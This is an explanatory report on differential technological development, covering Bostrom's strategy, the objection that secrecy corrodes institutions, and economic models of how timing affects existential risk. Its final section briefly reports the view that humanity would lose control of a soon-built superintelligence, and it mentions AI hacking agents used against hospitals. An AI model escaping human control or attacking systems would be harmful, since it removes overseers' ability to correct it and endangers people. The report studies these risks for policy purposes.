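# Differential Technological Development, Secrecy and the Institutions a Good Long-Term Future Needs

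## What is differential technological development, and why might it threaten institutions?

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, a research funder might pay for better vaccines but refuse to pay for experiments that could make a virus deadlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in 2002, and most of its supporters are people who worry about human extinction and the very long-term future.

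In 2020 Will Bradshaw, who shares those concerns, described how the strategy could defeat its own purpose. Slowing a technology may require keeping knowledge secret, and secrecy may damage the norms and institutions on which a good future depends. His worry rests on existential risk and long-termism, the same ideas that motivated the strategy.

### Existential risk and long-termism

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He placed a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years in a lesser category of disaster, because humanity could eventually recover from even that horror. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted existential disasters into four classes. Humanity might go extinct, stagnate for ever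 far below the level of technology it could have reached, reach that level in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. Only extinction requires everyone to die, and bad institutions could plausibly bring about some of the others. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but he warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. He expected most of the risk to come from new technology, because humanity has survived asteroids, eruptions and earthquakes for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence.

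Long-termism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Bostrom drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second destroys all the history that could have followed. Bostrom estimated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth, in expectation, a hundred million lives. This result depends on some contestable assumptions, which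 Bostrom listed: that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never be born will reject the last assumption, and therefore most of the estimated value.

### Changing the order and the timing

Bostrom's case for the strategy began with his 2002 argument that governments probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world contains many independent powers and relatively little surveillance, so people will violate a ban on a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but it would be useless against a self-replicating machine that could spread through the natural environment, since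 a single violation could kill everyone.

On this view, people can still affect how fast each technology arrives and in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, the building of devices to atomic precision, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could acquire offensive devices. Bostrom worried about the vulnerable period between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the deployment of an adequate defence.

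Bostrom (2019) worded the principle more fully in a paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, roughly the idea that some future invention could devastate civilisation by default. The principle is now to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", above all those that raise existential risk, and to "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". It now covers natural dangers, so a system for deflecting asteroids counts as protective even though no technology caused the threat. Bostrom also wrote of slowing "development" where he had earlier written of "implementation". He may have meant little by the switch, since his 2002 discussion also mentions delaying the development of biological weapons. But someone who wants to delay development has to intervene earlier, in research,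 where the knowledge first appears and secrecy becomes tempting.

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even if humanity will eventually develop every important technology, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He was discussing the objection that trying to steer technology is futile. Scientists who face a funding cut often argue this way, saying that if a technology is feasible, somebody will build it anyway. Bostrom formulated a "technological completion conjecture": unless research effectively stops everywhere, humanity will sooner or later obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give it. *Differential technological development*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage.

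Bostrom also noticed that researchers almost never use the futility argument against an increase in their own funding, though it should apply equally well. Self-interest is one explanation. Another is that the country which develops a harmful technology first may gain a small benefit while the whole world shares a larger harm. If the harm will come regardless, even a fairly altruistic government might take the benefit. Bostrom caricatures this reasoning with a scientist who regrets that a device will soon destroy the world but is pleased that "we got the grant to build it".

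In 2019 Bostrom explained how timing can matter even if every technology will eventually be developed. Ideally, a defence arrives before the weapon it counters. Failing that, a shorter gap between them means less time relying on other safeguards or luck. Delaying a dangerous invention can also help if civilisation is slowly getting better at coping with such inventions. Bostrom did not claim that this was enough. Where a defence is far harder to build than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage even once both technologies are mature, changing the order gives society more time but does not remove the danger.

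Bostrom may also have given up on bans too early. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares bans to locks on a house, which do not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He suggests that public opposition has stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to pursue. If that is right, commercial potential depends partly on public opinion, and supporters of the strategy have more ways to slow a technology than Bostrom assumes.

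### What the strategy is not

Bostrom rejected a general slowdown of technology. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Differential progress*, he offered differential technological development as an alternative way to respond to existential risk. On his definition, permanently ending technological development would itself be an existential disaster, because humanity would never realise its potential. It would also require nearly all inventive activity to stop everywhere, which he called hardly realistic. He did support giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. A cheaper and less conspicuous way to make bomb material would remove a barrier to proliferation, while at best making nuclear power slightly cheaper.

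Differential technological development aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, rather than to speed up progress across the board. The researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the summary *Differential technological development*, gave the long-termist reason for this focus. He argued that growth must eventually level off because of physical limits. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth century would have lived better, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. Changing the order of inventions, however, could determine whether humanity has a long-term future. Other writers think speed matters more than this argument suggests, partly because growth might itself reduce existential risk.

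Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed a broader aim, differential intellectual progress, and treated Bostrom's strategy as a special case of it. According to the LessWrong entry on *differential intellectual progress*, they defined it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". The idea is that wisdom should grow faster than power. Philosophical work on what is worth wanting could count, even if it never led to a device. Their example was artificial intelligence, where they wanted progress on safety to outpace progress on capability.

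The boundary between the two depends on what counts as a technology. In later work, Bostrom used the word broadly enough to include institutional designs, ideologies and ways of organising people. On that reading, a free press or an independent auditor could be a protective technology, meaning one that lowers the risk from nature or another technology, or replaces a riskier one. Anyone pursuing the strategy would then have to count damage to such institutions as a harm by the strategy's own standard.

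### Who has taken it up

The practice is much older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed techniques of defensive warfare and tried to make aggression impractical by sharing them with cities under threat.

The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the strategy in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He emphasized acceleration, arguing that even when nobody can stop a risky technology, people may be able to lower existential risk by advancing protective technologies relative to it.

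Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues brought the idea to a wider policy audience in *Differential technology development* (2022). People had already discussed it fairly widely, they wrote in their announcement, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept* (2022), "but within a limited community". They began from climate change, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies over polluting ones, and asked whether the same approach could work for synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Besides defences, they included safety technologies, which make a risky technology safer, and substitutes, which do the same job at lower risk. Their claims grew more modest with revision. In the subtitle of the original 2022 version, they called the approach a "responsible innovation principle", but by the end of 2023 they were calling it a "consideration", one lens that could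 suggest options for fuller assessment.

### Bradshaw's objection

An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. Bostrom described a case from Australia, where researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, yet the result quickly appeared in the open literature.

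This report uses "openness" in the same sense as the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's 1989 essay "The Weapon of Openness", to mean "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". This doesn't require publishing everything. A laboratory in an open society could keep a recipe secret, provided that citizens could learn enough to decide whether the laboratory should exist and how it should operate. It is hard to say how much they would need to know.

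In this report, an institution is an organisation, such as a ministry, court or university, or a lasting set of rules by which people make decisions together and hold one another to account. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, which people uphold mainly through approval and blame. For example, scientists are expected to report results that embarrass them, and officials are expected to answer a parliament truthfully, whether or not the law requires it.

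Bradshaw raised his objection at the end of a short review of Kantrowitz's essay. Kantrowitz had argued that secret programmes decay because outsiders can no longer catch their errors and abuses, and his concern was national security. Bradshaw carried the thought over to the far future. Long-termists may not mind slower technological progress, he wrote, but if secrecy corrodes norms and institutions, the good values that the far future depends on are less likely to survive. He gave the point only a few lines. Spelled out, it has four premises:

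1. Slowing a technology requires secrecy.
2. Secrecy corrodes the organisations that practise it.
3. The corrosion spreads to other organisations and lasts.
4. The norms it destroys are needed for a good long-term future.

If all four hold, the strategy damages something that its supporters have strong reason to protect.

The claim that slowing requires secrecy applies only to the half of the strategy that delays dangerous technologies. Funding a vaccine requires no secrecy, and the Mohists did their work by teaching. Delay may require it because, as Bostrom observed, once many people share a secret or a technology, it becomes extremely hard to stop it spreading further. Secrecy might be necessary for every kind of delay, or only for delaying technologies that a small group could build from a published description.

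Bradshaw uses "corrodes" to mean institutional decay, in which an organisation gradually loses its ability to find and correct error and abuse. A government might reasonably accept a steady cost, such as a secret laboratory wasting a tenth of its budget every year for thirty years. With corrosion, the waste would grow each year, and the people responsible for noticing it would become less able to do so.

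The decay threatens the far future only if it also spreads beyond the organisation where it began and lasts. It might spread through staff who carry bad habits into their next project, or through courts and legislatures that get used to accepting claims they cannot check. Damage that a reforming government repaired within twenty years could be a serious injustice to the people who lived through it, but it would matter very little on the timescale of Parfit's comparison unless something irreversible happened in the meantime.

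The remaining premise links present norms to a good future. Bostrom gave it some support in 2002, when he listed the "cultivation of traditions that help democracies prosper" among the developments that would be beneficial in almost all scenarios. His later category of a permanently flawed future suggests how losing such norms might matter. A society that could no longer notice and correct its mistakes might carry one of them into a lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. But the premise is more specific than this, because it requires that the norms secrecy erodes are the ones a good future needs.

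Nielsen arrived at a similar problem without starting from secrecy. He asks how a liberal society could strongly prioritise differential technological development "while preserving liberal values", and he treats this as unsolved. Bradshaw was tentative about the argument, finding Kantrowitz's reasoning plausible but thin on examples and sources. He concluded that if secrecy inevitably corrodes institutions, long-termists may have to accept some serious information hazards and reduce them as best they can by other means. If it does not, he thought that finding ways to keep certain things secret while preserving good institutions could be very important to getting to a good future.

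## How can changing the order or pace of technologies reduce risk?

Differential technological development can only work if one technology can lower the risk from another. Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of technology meant to do this: safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, gave examples of each in a chapter based partly on their paper.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

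A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. Carbon capture equipment cuts a coal-fired power station's emissions while letting it keep running. Permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make it harder for a thief or a rogue officer to set one off.

A defensive technology limits the harm from a risky technology without changing the risky technology itself. Sandberg's example is car safety features, such as seat belts and airbags, though these arguably change the car. A vaccine against an engineered virus would be a clearer case. Solar power is a substitute technology when it replaces coal.

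All three can arrive too late, but lateness matters more for some than others. A substitute can more easily replace a risky technology before people have built factories and habits around it. Safety technologies also work best early, and Sandberg thinks safety measures often fail when people add them late. He notes that the American military resented the permissive action links and took many years to put them into proper use, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. A vaccine, however, can still save many lives long after the disease has appeared.

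Sandbrink and colleagues started from the precedent of low-emission energy, which shows that a late substitute can still catch up. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but people kept investing in it. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time total shipments double. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price to about a ninth. In the first version of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues argued that the strategy can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

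Sandberg thinks solar power is a better model for speeding up a technology than the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Those crash programmes probably brought their technologies forward by at least a decade, but each was part of an arms race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

The order in which technologies arrive is often partly accidental. Some inventions go undeveloped for a long time because nobody invests in them, even though people already know how they would work. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, he suggests, the New World could have avoided the enormous epidemics that followed European contact. Early technologies also shape later ones, because they attract investment, set standards and influence the first regulations.

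Speeding up a protective technology usually takes less agreement than holding back a dangerous one. Suppose 20 well-meaning laboratories could each develop a dangerous technology, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 88 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect is helpful for protective technologies. If 20 funders each have a 10 per cent chance of seeing the value of a vaccine project, the chance that at least one pays for it is also about 88 per cent.

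### How the vulnerable period adds up

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weapon arrives in year 0 and creates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe every year until a complete defence arrives in year 20. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 98 per cent in any one year and 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67 per cent, over all twenty, so the total risk is about 33 per cent. The table shows how the total risk changes when people shift the arrival dates.

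| What people do | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Vulnerable period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 0 | Year 20 | 20 years | 33% |
| Delay the weapon by 10 years | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years | 18% |
| Hasten the defence by 10 years | Year 0 | Year 10 | 10 years | 18% |
| Delay both by 10 years | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 years | 33% |
| Delay the weapon by 10 years, which sets the defence back 8 | Year 10 | Year 28 | 18 years | 30% |
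| Delay the weapon by 10 years, which sets the defence back 12 | Year 10 | Year 32 | 22 years | 36% |

The total risk depends only on how much time passes between the arrival of the two technologies. Delaying both by ten years gives everyone ten more safe years, which benefits the people alive at the time, but a catastrophe is just as likely in the end.

In the fifth row, people can only build the defence by studying the danger, as when vaccine developers need to work with the virus. Delaying the weapon by five years then shortens the vulnerable period by only one year. In the last row, the delay does more harm than good, which could happen if officials classified the relevant research and this delayed the defence for longer than it delayed the weapon.

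Even a modest change in timing can be valuable. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep useful and harmful technology apart for more than about a decade, and he thought attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeeded for perhaps five years. Clancy quotes him in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) but replies that several years could matter a great deal if artificial intelligence may soon transform society. In the example, shortening the vulnerable period by five years cuts the total risk from 33 to 26 per cent.

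The example also assumes a perfect defence. If the defence instead cut the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, the total risk over the century after the weapon's arrival would be about 43 per cent with a 20-year vulnerable period and 32 per cent with a 10-year one. Over a thousand years, it would be around 90 per cent in both cases. Someone who cares mainly about the far future therefore needs a defence that keeps improving as well as arriving early.

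### State risk, step risk and the value of waiting

The weapon in this example creates a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroid strikes and nuclear war are also state risks. People face a step risk once, during a transition such as the arrival of a new technology. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*, and McAleese (2022) used it in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* to work out when delay helps.

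Delaying a technology that would have ended a state risk increases total risk, because the world stays exposed for longer. Delay can reduce a step risk, but only if people prepare during the extra time.

McAleese applied this to an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. He assumed that such a system would be able to end most other existential risks if it were aligned, meaning its goals were compatible with human interests, but could cause a catastrophe if it were not. He guessed that the chance of catastrophe would be about 50 per cent if someone built the system in 2022, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point.

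He used Toby Ord's estimates to calculate the harm from waiting. Ord put the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each. Together with natural pandemics, these state risks come to about 0.003 per cent a year. By these estimates, a year of delay does about 300 times as much good as harm, and humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

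Other step risks weaken the case for delaying superintelligence. Ord's estimates of existential risk from engineered pandemics and other dangers from human activity, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 per cent this century. A safe superintelligence might help humanity through these other transitions if it came first, so some people might want to hurry it. McAleese thinks this could easily backfire by leaving less time for safety research. He prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies too, so that humanity does not face them while it waits for superintelligence.

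McAleese is unsure whether other step risks outweigh the benefit of waiting, but his figures seem to favour delay, at least at first. If the 8 per cent were spread evenly over the century, a year of waiting would add about 0.08 percentage points of risk, a twelfth of what he thinks a year of safety research removes. However, his estimate for safety research is a guess that he calls very uncertain, and later years of research may remove less risk if the easiest progress comes first. Delay may also make the step itself riskier, for example if computers become so cheap that many small groups could build the system.

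### The argument for passing through danger faster

Some economists have argued that faster progress could make humanity safer, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. Aschenbrenner (2020) studied a model in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety. With moderate values for the model's parameters, existential risk first rises and then falls as the economy grows. He called the dangerous period a "time of perils", when people can destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to want to spend sufficiently on safety.

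Wealth matters in this model because extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. A second car improves someone's life less than the first did, but they would still lose everything by dying. A rich society is therefore willing to give up more consumption for a small gain in its chance of survival. Clancy describes some evidence that fits this pattern, including the growing share of research devoted to health and the rising cost of health, safety and environmental regulation since 1970. He notes that the evidence is only correlational.

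*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) adds a reason why faster development could reduce risk, one that doesn't depend on how much people want to spend on safety. Faster development means less time at each level of technology. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on the current level. A civilisation that moves through the levels twice as fast reaches the most dangerous one sooner but spends half as long there.

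In the invented example, if all research runs at double speed once the weapon exists, the defence arrives after 10 years instead of 20, and the total risk falls from 33 to 18 per cent. At half speed, the defence takes 40 years and the total risk rises to 55 per cent, because a general slowdown that begins after the weapon has arrived makes the vulnerable period longer. Delaying both technologies by ten years would move that period to a later date without changing its length.

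Later versions made the conclusion more precise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) specified that they were considering "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all kinds of technology speed up together. In the December 2025 version, they asked which growth rate minimises existential risk and found that it "is typically positive and may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). They criticised earlier models in which a society that stops developing is perfectly safe, arguing that stopping can leave people exposed indefinitely to any risky technology that already exists.

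These results compare faster and slower progress overall, so they count against slowing everything down, which Bostrom also rejected. They are compatible with differential technological development, since somebody who could speed up only the protective technologies would presumably do better still.

The argument about time works for state risks but not for step risks. If each dangerous invention brings a one-off risk when it arrives, moving faster means running the same risks sooner. If people also have less time to prepare, the risks get larger, as in McAleese's case.

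The argument about wealth works only if societies that are willing to pay more for safety actually become safer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter doubted that the level of consumption was the key factor, because countries may pay for dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they are. If they could solve that problem, they could have both high consumption and very low risk. This seems a serious objection to the argument about wealth, unless growth also makes countries more willing to cooperate. It weakens the argument about time less, because a faster-moving society would still get its defences sooner if it builds them at all.

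### The benefits and risks of a year of science

Clancy asked whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science, given that new discoveries may help terrorists engineer deadlier viruses. He compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause leaves people with somewhat lower incomes and worse health in the long run, but it delays the time when small groups can make such viruses. He borrowed the name "time of perils" for this more dangerous period and assumed it would begin around 2038.

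He introduced the calculation with the example of a parent who wants to do their best for a child and a future grandchild. The dangerous period will begin the day the child is born, unless the parent can pause science and postpone it by a year. During this period everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year. An extra year of danger therefore reduces the child's expected welfare by a fraction *d* of a lifetime's welfare, and the grandchild's by the same amount, because a child who dies will never become a parent. The total expected loss is 2*d* of a lifetime's welfare.

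Clancy estimated that a year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through better health. These gains total 0.386 per cent and the loss is 2*d*, so the break-even value of *d* is about 0.2 per cent a year.

His fuller models gave break-even values of about 0.15 per cent, or 0.13 per cent with a more realistic treatment of health. By the estimate he used, Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021. Setting extinction aside, science would have to cause something worse than that every year for a pause to be worthwhile.

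Several of his assumptions favour the pause. He estimated that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered virus could cross borders within weeks. He also assumed a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends become useless for predicting the effects of policy. That assumption gives the near-term harms more weight than the distant benefits.

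Clancy estimated the actual danger from a forecasting tournament on existential risks. About half of the participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, and the others were specialists. He inferred that the superforecasters expected engineered pandemics to add about 0.002 per cent to everyone's yearly risk of death, while the biosecurity specialists expected about 0.04 per cent. Only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, but both estimates are well below the break-even value. Still leaving out extinction, he concluded that a dollar spent on science does roughly 50 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year.

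The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy inferred a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023 per cent from the specialists' forecasts, more than a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. He then calculated how valuable the long-run future would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile, using the welfare of everyone alive today over one year as his unit. The threshold was roughly 100 to 500 units with the specialists' forecasts, depending on the model of health, and roughly 20,000 to 90,000 with the superforecasters'.

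Long-termists may well value the future at more than either threshold. Bostrom's conservative scenario, in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, contains as many years of life as today's population would live in 125 million years. Even a one in a thousand chance of such a future would be worth more than Clancy's highest threshold. Anyone who accepts Clancy's basic model and does not discount future lives should therefore want the pause, whichever group of forecasters is right.

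Clancy did not draw this conclusion himself. He thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because pessimism in the tournament seemed to be general, with the participants who worried most about artificial intelligence also giving much higher odds of a catastrophe from natural causes such as asteroids. If the specialists are right, he sees an even chance that scientists have already made the discoveries a bioterrorist would need, in which case pausing science would not postpone the danger. He also sees an even chance that faster science would help end the danger. Multiplying the chances that the specialists are right, that the discoveries have not yet been made and that faster science would not help gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

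Clancy acknowledges that a 6 per cent chance of a vast loss could still outweigh everything else, but he declines to calculate the expected value because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond historical experience. His worry is reasonable, but his 50 per cent figures are guesses too, and a long-termist may not be willing to ignore such a large loss. He recommends treating faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals and funding both, which has a lot in common with the half of Bostrom's strategy that speeds up protective technologies.

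### Speed limits when nobody knows the harm in advance

Sometimes people can only find out how dangerous a technology is by using it more widely. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should control a firm in this situation. In the paper's model, the technology is either good or bad for society and nobody knows which. People can learn by scaling it up or by waiting to see what happens at the current scale. Scaling up is risky because the firm can't reverse it, while waiting delays any benefits.

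The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, perhaps because it keeps much of the gain while others suffer much of the harm. The firm may also know more than the regulator.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and forbids the firm from going faster. The firm can go more slowly without penalty. The regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow a new gene therapy for 100 patients, and then for 1,000 if no serious side effects have appeared after two years.

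They proved that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, however the firm learns and however strongly it favours risk. No policy can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no tax or rule can do better than the path the regulator would have chosen for itself. If a better-informed firm goes more slowly than the limit, society benefits, because a firm that is keener on risk than society will hold back only when the evidence would make society want to hold back as well.

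They also showed that, if the technology has finitely many possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway through. Under other policies, the firm might act strategically to influence later rules, or the regulator might find that carrying out its earlier threats no longer makes sense.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a bad technology can become a good one over time, for instance because researchers develop vaccines or governments pass suitable laws. They assume that this change gets no easier, and may get harder, as the technology grows. Waiting then gives people time to build protection as well as to learn, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. The extended model resembles differential technological development, because the regulator holds back a risky technology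 while people develop defences against it.

The result depends on several assumptions. The regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the rule. The firm's interests must be a distorted version of society's, so the proof does not cover a group that wants to cause harm. The proof also treats harm as losses that continue over time, but if scaling up could cause extinction, no one would be left to learn from it. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's information, so a developer who hides what it knows can leave society worse protected. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the question of where to set the limits on scale, and who should set and enforce them, to "democratic deliberation".

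### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement between Clancy's basic model and the growth models comes from different assumptions about what ends the dangerous period. In Clancy's basic model, faster science makes the period start earlier but not end sooner, because it ends only when something else, such as transformative artificial intelligence, changes the world, so an extra year of science adds a year of danger. In the growth models, progress also brings the defences, or the wealth to pay for them, so faster progress can shorten the dangerous period.

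Clancy takes this second possibility seriously. Research funding tends to go to the diseases that kill the most people, and it can shift quickly in a crisis. About 5 per cent of academic papers published after May 2020 were about Covid-19. The forecasters also expected the danger to decline eventually. On Clancy's reading, the specialists put the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic at 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13 per cent later in the century. But responding to a crisis only helps if people survive it, and it's not clear how much of the expected decline comes from better science.

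Clancy also calculated how much protection faster science would have to provide. In his model the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average, so an extra year makes it about 2 per cent longer. To compensate, the extra science would need to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 per cent for the whole period. He estimated that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 per cent. If its effect on extinction risk is similar, speeding up science in general would not be enough, but research aimed at defences might be. This is a good argument for differential development, provided that people can tell which research is protective.

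The papers also differ on whether a society is safe if it adopts no new technology. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a society that doesn't use the technology only misses out on the benefits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that something dangerous already exists. A speed limit therefore makes most sense for a technology that isn't yet widely used, and the case for moving faster is stronger when a danger already exists and only new technology can reduce it.

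All of these authors weigh slower development against lost benefits or longer exposure to danger, but Bradshaw's objection adds another possible harm, damage to institutions. In the invented example, delaying the weapon by ten years cut the total risk from 33 to 18 per cent. Suppose the delay required secrecy, and the secrecy made governments so much worse at noticing and correcting mistakes that the yearly risk doubled to 4 per cent. The total risk would then be about 34 per cent, slightly higher than without the delay.

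## Can protective technologies be told from dangerous ones in advance?

To speed up protective technologies, a funder has to recognise them before anyone has built them. Nielsen doubts that people can do this well enough for the strategy to guide decisions. Supporters often shorten Bostrom's definition to a preference for defensive technologies over offensive ones, but Nielsen finds that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about which are which, with some calling a technology obviously defensive and others calling it obviously offensive. This worries him because funders increasingly choose projects for being protective, and those who choose wrongly could create more danger than they remove.

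### Nielsen's five examples

A nuclear second-strike force consists of weapons that could survive an attack and hit back, such as missiles on submarines. It is defensive because it discourages other countries from using nuclear weapons, but it also has an offensive side, since its owner could use it to devastate another country. Nielsen thinks the balance between the two may depend on the owner's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with other countries and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. The same submarines could therefore make the world safer at first and more dangerous after a change of government.

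When President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield for the United States, in the programme known as "Star Wars", many analysts feared that it would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield destroys only incoming missiles and so seems purely defensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles and the shield stops 90 per cent of those that arrive. If the Soviet Union attacks with all of them, 100 get through and the United States is in ruins anyway. If the United States attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, Soviet leaders can retaliate with only 100, and 10 get through. The shield is therefore most useful to a country that has already attacked. Soviet leaders could work this out too, and Nielsen notes that fear of a first strike might have pushed them into something rash.

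Brain-computer interfaces connect a person's brain directly to a machine. Some people consider them protective because they might strengthen human thinking and put us on a more equal footing with very capable artificial intelligence. But a company or government might also use them to influence or dominate the people who wear them. Nielsen thinks much depends on choices developers have yet to make, such as who owns the system and how centralised and secure it is. Until they make those choices, there may be no right answer about whether the technology is protective.

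Nielsen counts vaccines as protective on the whole, but a government could withhold a vaccine from a group it wanted to harm. It could also develop a vaccine as part of a biological weapons programme and immunise its own side before releasing the disease, in which case the vaccine helps to make the weapon usable. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox, relying on their existing immunity.

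Nielsen's last example is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Many people see it as a possible defence against climate change, but in 2019 Bostrom advised against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate. Nielsen takes this to mean that Bostrom considered geoengineering an obviously offensive technology. That seems a little unfair, since Bostrom warned only against forms that a lone individual could use. But careful users could also cause harm. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the stratosphere, has warned that geoengineering might disrupt the Indian monsoon, and with it the food supply of a large part of the world's population.

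Most of these doubts, apart from the one about the monsoon, are about how people will behave rather than about physics. Classifying a missile shield in advance as protective or dangerous would require predicting who will own it and how their rivals will react, which is probably harder than predicting whether it will work.

Tools that help attackers can also help defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers a future in which capable AI hacking agents are widely available. A company could use these agents to test its own product before release, measure the risk accurately, and drop a feature or keep a system offline if the risk was too high. But a criminal could use the same agents against a hospital that had never run such a test.

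Bostrom's classification depended partly on which country developed the technology. In 2002 he called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless they came from "countries we identify as responsible". He welcomed those because they increased "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Two rival governments that each considered themselves responsible would classify the same invention in opposite ways.

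### Superintelligence and surveillance in Bostrom's 2002 paper

In the same paper, Bostrom listed technologies that seemed especially worth promoting because they could reduce many risks. The list included superintelligence and surveillance.

He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what", so the main question was what should come before it. An early superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the vulnerable period after the first dangerous self-replicating machines appeared. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was for people who think it important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, since nanotechnology would make that much easier.

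Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He also objects that superintelligence would make the danger from nanotechnology worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject more of the argument. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, and they think that if superintelligence is built soon, humanity will by default lose control of it and probably die out. They want governments to prepare for an internationally coordinated halt that might have to last decades while researchers learn how to proceed safely. If waiting can lower the danger that much, it matters little that humanity must face superintelligence eventually. They also doubt that defences can keep up with attacks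 in every important field, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend against.

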